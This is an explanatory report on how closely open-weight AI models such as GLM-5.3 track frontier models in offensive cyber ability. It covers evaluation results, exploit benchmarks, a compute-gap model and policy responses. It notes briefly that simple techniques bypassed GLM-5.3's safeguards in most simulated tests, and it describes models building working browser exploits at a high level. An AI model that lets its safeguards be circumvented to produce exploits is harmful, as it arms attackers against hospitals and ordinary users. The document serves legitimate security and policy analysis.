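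The estimate combines two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Of these, 18 suited people with technical training but little security experience, and eight required an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

The second kind was a cyber range, a simulated computer network that the model tries to take over. One of AISI's ranges, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens.

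Two other groups got similar results. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*, Lyptus Research used a measure of task length like METR's.

| Measurement | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
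| AISI, 70 short tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, "The Last Ones" | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Lyptus, 291 timed tasks | open models in general | 5.7 months |

Lyptus also found that the length of tasks leading models could handle had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models were about one doubling behind, so they could handle tasks about half as long.

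These lags are a little longer than the four months that Epoch AI found for general ability. AISI considers its range results weaker evidence than its short-task results because it has only a few ranges. A model that knows enough about security can also get stuck on a range because it loses track of a long job. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

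The more important limitation is that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February, before the jump in April. AISI warned that we can't tell from its result whether open-weight models would match that jump as quickly. Ho (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, judged Mythos Preview to be about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws. On that trend, closed models would have reached its level in November 2026, and open-weight models would follow four to seven months later, between March and June 2027.

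### Has an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview?

One had come close at writing exploits by the end of August. The evidence comes mostly from ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model receives a vulnerable version of the software and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for milestones that range from crashing the program to running arbitrary code.

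| Model | Score | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57% | US government |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | Zhipu, its developer |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | US government |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | US and UK governments |
| GLM-5.2 | 21% | US government |

Kimi K3 looked like evidence that the jump would be hard to match. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model never managed to run its own code on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20. It also completed "The Last Ones" in only one of ten attempts. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed it in six of ten attempts in May.

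Zhipu then announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) gives its ExploitBench score as 54.4%, more than double its predecessor's. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Zhipu says it kept GLM-5.2's base model and only scaled up post-training. If Zhipu's figures are right, two months of post-training were enough to close most of the gap. The remaining three-point difference means little, because two government assessments of GLM-5.2 also differed by about that much.

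Anthropic agreed that models about as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived" (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). In its simulated tests, simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never got around Claude's. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in making open releases look dangerous, but it has a less obvious interest in admitting that a rival has nearly caught up.

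Other tests were less favourable to GLM-5.3. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three of them at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but the leading models did better. If we count Barry's estimated six to seven months back from the August announcement, GLM-5.3 was level with the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview.

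By December, an open-weight model had roughly matched Mythos Preview at turning known flaws into exploits, but nobody had shown that one could match it at carrying out a complete attack on a network. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, may be stronger than GLM-5.3.

Even for exploits, the lag depends on when we start counting. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Zhipu held back the weights for two weeks of safety testing, which puts their release at about 28 August. That was 185 days after Anthropic's staff first had Mythos Preview, 143 days after selected companies in Project Glasswing got it and 80 days after the public got Fable 5. Defenders at those companies therefore had a head start about two months longer than everyone else's.

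By then the most capable closed models had advanced further. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had taken over a much better protected network in every completed run. Unlike "The Last Ones", this range has no planted route in.

### When an attack becomes cheap

Once an attacker can download a model, its developer can't monitor its use, ban the attacker or withdraw the model. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that this makes cheap private models more important than restricted frontier models. Most criminal groups aren't held back by one very hard task, and an agent that helps with many ordinary tasks could change their work a great deal.

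Price differences are already large. For short tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek-V4-Pro cost $0.28, at the developers' advertised prices. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could use Mozilla's security fixes to attack its Firefox browser. Mozilla publishes these fixes shortly before users receive them, and they reveal where the flaws are. The researchers gave the model up to 48 hours to attack each of six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. For each of the six, it built a web page that could read files from the computer of anyone who visited it, at a cost of about $1,000 in compute per version.

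Preparing the experiment had cost more than $100,000, and the attacks on the latest versions also needed a second flaw that the public didn't know about. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October after the researchers reported it. Similar attacks on Chrome failed, although the researchers spent about $100,000 on them too. A cheap exploit therefore doesn't mean that every target is cheap to attack, and an attacker would also have to get people to visit the page.

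### Catching up on one measure, falling behind on another

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) argues that whether developers with small budgets will eventually catch up with the frontier depends on how we measure capability.

In their model, a leader and a follower start with the same effective compute, *C*₀. Better chips multiply what each dollar buys by *h* every year, and better algorithms and data multiply it by *a*. The follower's budget stays fixed, while the leader's compute also grows by a factor *i* each year from extra investment. After *t* years they have:

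follower: *C*₀ × (*h* × *a*)^*t*

leader: *C*₀ × (*h* × *a* × *i*)^*t*.

The leader's advantage in compute grows forever, but it may matter less and less. Suppose that *h* × *a* is ten, *i* is also ten, and a hundredfold increase in effective compute halves the chance of a mistake at each step of a task. (Fogelson and colleagues derive a similar figure, about ninetyfold, from a published scaling law. The growth in spending is unrealistically fast, to keep the arithmetic simple.) The leader then halves its error rate every year and the follower every two years. If both start with a 1% chance of a mistake per step, the results are:

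| Year | Leader's success on a 100-step task | Follower's success | Leader's task length at 50% success | Follower's task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 37% | 69 steps | 69 steps |
| 2 | 78% | 61% | 277 | 138 |
| 4 | 94% | 78% | 1,109 | 277 |
| 8 | 99.6% | 94% | 17,744 | 1,109 |

On the 100-step task, the gap between the two developers' models grows to about 17 percentage points and then shrinks towards zero, because scores can't exceed 100%. The gap between the same models in task length keeps growing. The developers start out equal, but by year 8 the leader's model can handle tasks 16 times as long as the follower's model can.

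Fogelson and colleagues call a measure "meek" if the gap eventually disappears and "mighty" if it doesn't. They prove that every measure with an upper limit is meek. A measure without a limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log *C*, which itself grows extremely slowly. In the example, the logarithm of the leader's compute approaches twice the logarithm of the follower's, so even a score that grew as log log *C* would leave a gap that approaches log 2 instead of zero.

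In chess, for example, the best programs may keep improving for a long time, but a program on a cheap phone can already beat the world champion, so someone who only wants to beat humans no longer needs the best program.

Improving some dangerous abilities past a certain point may also add little to the harm. One example is reliably reproducing a known software flaw, which a small developer's model will eventually be able to do. But an attacker may care about how many targets it can hit, how fast it can work, or whether it can outwit a defender with a newer model, and in those contests the leader can stay ahead indefinitely.

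The gap in scores can shrink while the lag grows. In the table, the follower reaches the leader's year 2 results in year 4 and its year 4 results in year 8, so the lag doubles from two years to four. The measured lag of real open-weight models has been roughly steady, which suggests that their developers' budgets have been growing as well. The model in the table therefore fits a university or a small company better than it fits Moonshot or Zhipu.

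#### If efficiency gains don't reach everyone

Fogelson and colleagues' model uses the same *h* and *a* for both developers, an assumption similar to the "same recipe" thesis. They acknowledge that a leading company may keep its best algorithms or data to itself, but argue that the follower still catches up on measures with an upper limit, as long as some of the leader's progress reaches it.

That is true in the long run, but the wait can be much longer. Suppose secrecy and chip restrictions cut the follower's yearly gain from tenfold to about threefold. It then takes four years to halve its error rate. It reaches a 78% success rate on the 100-step task in year 8 instead of year 4, and the gap in year 8 is 22 points instead of six. If no gains reach it, its success rate stays at 37%.

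For security policy, a four-year delay could matter more than the eventual result. A shared recipe therefore matters most for its effect on how soon small developers reach a dangerous threshold.

### What governments and laboratories could do

#### Restricting chips

If compute is the main difference between developers, export controls on advanced chips should slow China's laboratories, and American laboratories gain little by hiding their methods. By the lag formula, halving a follower's compute adds about three months to its lag if effective compute grows twelvefold a year, and about two months if it grows fiftyfold. The delay grows if controls also keep the follower's compute from rising as fast as the leader's.

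In April, Epoch AI thought Chinese companies were unlikely to narrow the gap much for two or three years, because of the controls and the difficulty of making enough chips at home. It quoted Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, who thought the gap might be widening. But Chinese companies can smuggle chips or rent them through the cloud.

GLM-5.3 is the best argument against relying on export controls. Zhipu came close to Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits while the controls were in force, and without training a new base model. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that controls can delay a rival from reaching an ability with a fixed threshold, but cannot stop it. Controls on exports to China also do not prevent a rich American company from publishing the weights of a dangerous model. They make more sense for keeping a national lead in open-ended abilities than for keeping a particular skill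 from spreading.

#### Restricting access to the strongest models

If rivals keep up mainly by distillation, a laboratory can slow them by limiting who uses its best model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* proposed that distillation might explain Kimi K3's weak results. That would be plausible if Moonshot had trained it heavily on answers from closed models that refused to write exploits, since those answers would contain few examples of the skill.

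GLM-5.3 makes this argument harder to judge. Shortly before the model's release, Anthropic accused Zhipu of distilling Claude, so distillation may have helped. But exploits are well suited to ordinary RL because a program can check whether they work. A developer with good training tasks may therefore not need a teacher model, and restricting access to such models would then do little to slow the developer.

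Restrictions also work only if every developer with a comparable model adopts them. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using their most capable models for cybersecurity work, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Zhipu withheld GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and then let anyone download them. The White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk reportedly don't cover open models (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*).

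A restricted release can still be worthwhile, even if it only gives defenders a head start. Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. But a small company or a hospital outside the programme gets no such help.

#### Planning for a lead of months

If neither chip controls nor restricted access slows the spread much, defenders should assume that attackers will have today's best capabilities within months. Ament and colleagues suggest that software makers keep fixes private until release, and release them faster. Firefox and Chrome already ship updates every week, but GLM-5.3's fastest successful attack took 12 hours. Ament and colleagues also advise against fixing several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them.

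Many organisations can't move that quickly. Papadatos, a critic of open releases quoted by The Next Web, points out that a hospital can't change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Five months' warning may be little better than none for a hospital. This is a good reason to put the burden of defence on the companies that write and host hospitals' software, which can protect many customers with one update.

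Others think the danger is exaggerated. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisited his earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April. He had pointed out that little seemed to have changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. By 30 October, after a wave of serious flaws that people called "Black October", he still largely agreed with his claim, but he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

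Defenders had been using Mythos Preview for months by the time attackers could download GLM-5.3, so the limited damage doesn't show that the warnings were wrong. Defenders can use open-weight models too. Hugging Face, which hosts many of these models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach.
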